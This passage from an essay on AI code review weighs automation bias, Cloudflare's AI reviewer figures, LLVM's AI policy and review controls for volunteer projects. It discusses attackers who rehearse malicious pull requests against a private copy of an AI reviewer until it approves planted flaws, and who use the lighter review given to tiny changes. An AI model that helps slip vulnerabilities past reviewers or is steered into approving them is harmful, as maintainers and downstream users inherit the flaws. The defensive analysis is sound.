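That is evidence of steering more than of blind trust. The experiment didn't give anyone a false approval of a planted vulnerability, and no published study seems to have done so with real maintainers. In a medical study closer to that design, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed 27 radiologists ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. Code review differs from reading X-rays in many ways, but programmers are unlikely to be immune to this bias.

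*Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale*, Cloudflare's April 2026 account of the AI reviewer it built for its own programmers, reports that people forced an approval over the AI's objections in only 288 of 48,095 pull requests (0.6%). This rate is weak evidence of how much programmers defer to the reviewer, because they can also reply that a problem won't be fixed. The system then treats the problem as resolved, so many disagreements need no override. The rate also doesn't measure what the reviewer missed, since nobody has to override a mistaken approval.

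As a low-effort precaution, the human reviewer of a sensitive change can form a view before reading the AI's comments or approval assessment.

### Whether to use an AI reviewer for strangers at all

Alexopoulos and colleagues think that telling developers about the limits of AI review may be the most effective countermeasure. They also suggest that, for now, projects could remove security-focused AI review for pull requests from untrusted contributors, because it may create false confidence. They expect this to become less necessary later as reviewers improve, especially with reviewers that don't see the author's text.

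The opposing view is that an imperfect reviewer is better than none. The 73% figure is untraceable, but many pull requests would clearly get no review otherwise. Honest mistakes are also far more common than attacks, and a project that switches off security review for newcomers loses the reviewer's help with those mistakes.

In the layered example, the person misses 30% of harmful changes when reviewing without an AI. With an AI that misses 20%, the pair can't miss more than 20%, even if the person approves everything the AI approves. So against an ordinary flaw, a person who defers to the AI wastes their own effort, but the project is still better off than it would be without the AI.

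Against an attacker who has practised on a private copy, the AI reviewer adds so little protection that a modest loss of human attention can outweigh it. In the experiments by Alexopoulos and colleagues, Claude Code approved 76% of repeat reviews of the successful attacks. If a person working alone would miss 30% of attacks, and misses the same share of those the AI approves, the pair miss about 23%. But if the AI's approval makes the person careless, so that they miss 60%, the pair miss 46%. The pair do worse than the person alone once the person's miss rate rises above about 39%. The 30% is invented, but any similar figure leads to the same conclusion.

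Removing AI review makes most sense for a project where a competent person reads every outside contribution and attackers can copy the reviewer, and little sense where nobody would read the change anyway. Alternatively, a project can keep most of the benefit by letting the AI reviewer comment on a stranger's pull request or block it, but never approve it or call it safe. Some false confidence would remain, because people can read a lack of comments as approval.

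#### Cloudflare's deployment

Cloudflare's system is the best-documented case for using AI review widely. Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, it completed 131,246 reviews in 5,169 repositories. Up to seven specialised models each check a change for one kind of problem. A more powerful model then removes duplicates, checks doubtful findings and makes the decision, which can be to approve the change or block the merge. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds, and reviews cost $1.19 on average, or about $156,000 for the month.

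Cloudflare deliberately biased the system towards approval. A single warning in an otherwise clean change doesn't block it, and the instructions for the security model exclude risks that depend on unlikely conditions. The result is about 1.2 findings per review, few enough that programmers read them. The security model produced 11,985 findings, of which it rated 484 critical. (Cloudflare says that this 4% is the highest share of any of its reviewers, but by its own figures the code quality model rated almost 9% of its findings critical.)

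Small changes get a lighter review to save money. A change of ten lines or fewer normally goes to one general reviewer instead of the specialists, unless a file's location suggests that it concerns security. An attacker could exploit this, since a vulnerability can be very small. The shell command in the example from Melo and colleagues would probably qualify for the lightest review.

These choices are easier to defend inside a company. The programmers are employees whom Cloudflare has identified and can question, so the main danger is honest error. The system also reads a programmer's reasons for disagreeing and may withdraw its objection, which is sensible among colleagues but would be risky with strangers. Cloudflare gives no detection rate for planted flaws, and says that the system "isn't a replacement for human code review", at least with current models. It says the system regularly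 struggles with subtle timing errors and effects on other systems, among other things.

#### LLVM's policy

LLVM, a large open-source compiler project, set stricter rules in its *AI Tool Use Policy*, adopted in early 2026. The policy allows contributors to use AI but requires a person to read the output before asking others to look at it. It bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval, including review tools that post comments nobody has checked. It permits AI reviewers that people choose to use and whose output a person checks.

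LLVM adopted the policy mainly to save its maintainers the time of reading and answering machine-written text, not to stop the attacks described here. But the policy rules out the arrangement that helps attackers most, in which a machine's approval counts toward the merge rule without anyone having looked at it. It also means LLVM goes without the automatic first check that a project with fewer reviewers might need.

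### What a volunteer project can manage

Many of these controls are settings that take an hour to turn on and little effort afterwards, and GitHub offers branch protection and code owners to public projects free of charge. A volunteer project can reasonably do the following:

- require a maintainer's approval for outside contributions, and keep Copilot's approvals from counting;
- cancel approvals when the diff changes;
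- name owners for the build scripts, the automation and the AI reviewer's instructions;
- hold strangers' automation until someone has looked at it, and give the AI reviewer no secrets beyond the key it needs.

A project with one maintainer can't require a second person to approve the maintainer's own changes. GitHub's exemption for administrators lets the maintainer work alone while everyone else still needs approval. However, an attacker who gets into the maintainer's account is also exempt, so a login method that resists phishing matters more for such a project than any review setting.

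Other controls need dedicated staff. Someone has to investigate a detector's alarms on the day they arrive, keep private tests for old vulnerabilities, maintain isolated machines for a reviewer that runs code, and issue and revoke signing keys. A company can also set these rules for the whole organisation, so the administrator of a single repository can't switch them off. A small project can do part of the work for reproducible builds. It can at least build its release package automatically from the repository, instead of on a maintainer's computer, and leave the independent rebuilding to the Linux distributions that package the program.

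Two-person review is the hardest control for volunteers, and pressing for it can backfire. Pressure to add a second maintainer helped Jia Tan get that role at XZ Utils. A project that needs a second reviewer to satisfy a rule may accept someone it hardly knows. Until it finds someone it trusts, recording honestly that only one person reviewed the change is safer than getting a second approval from a stranger.
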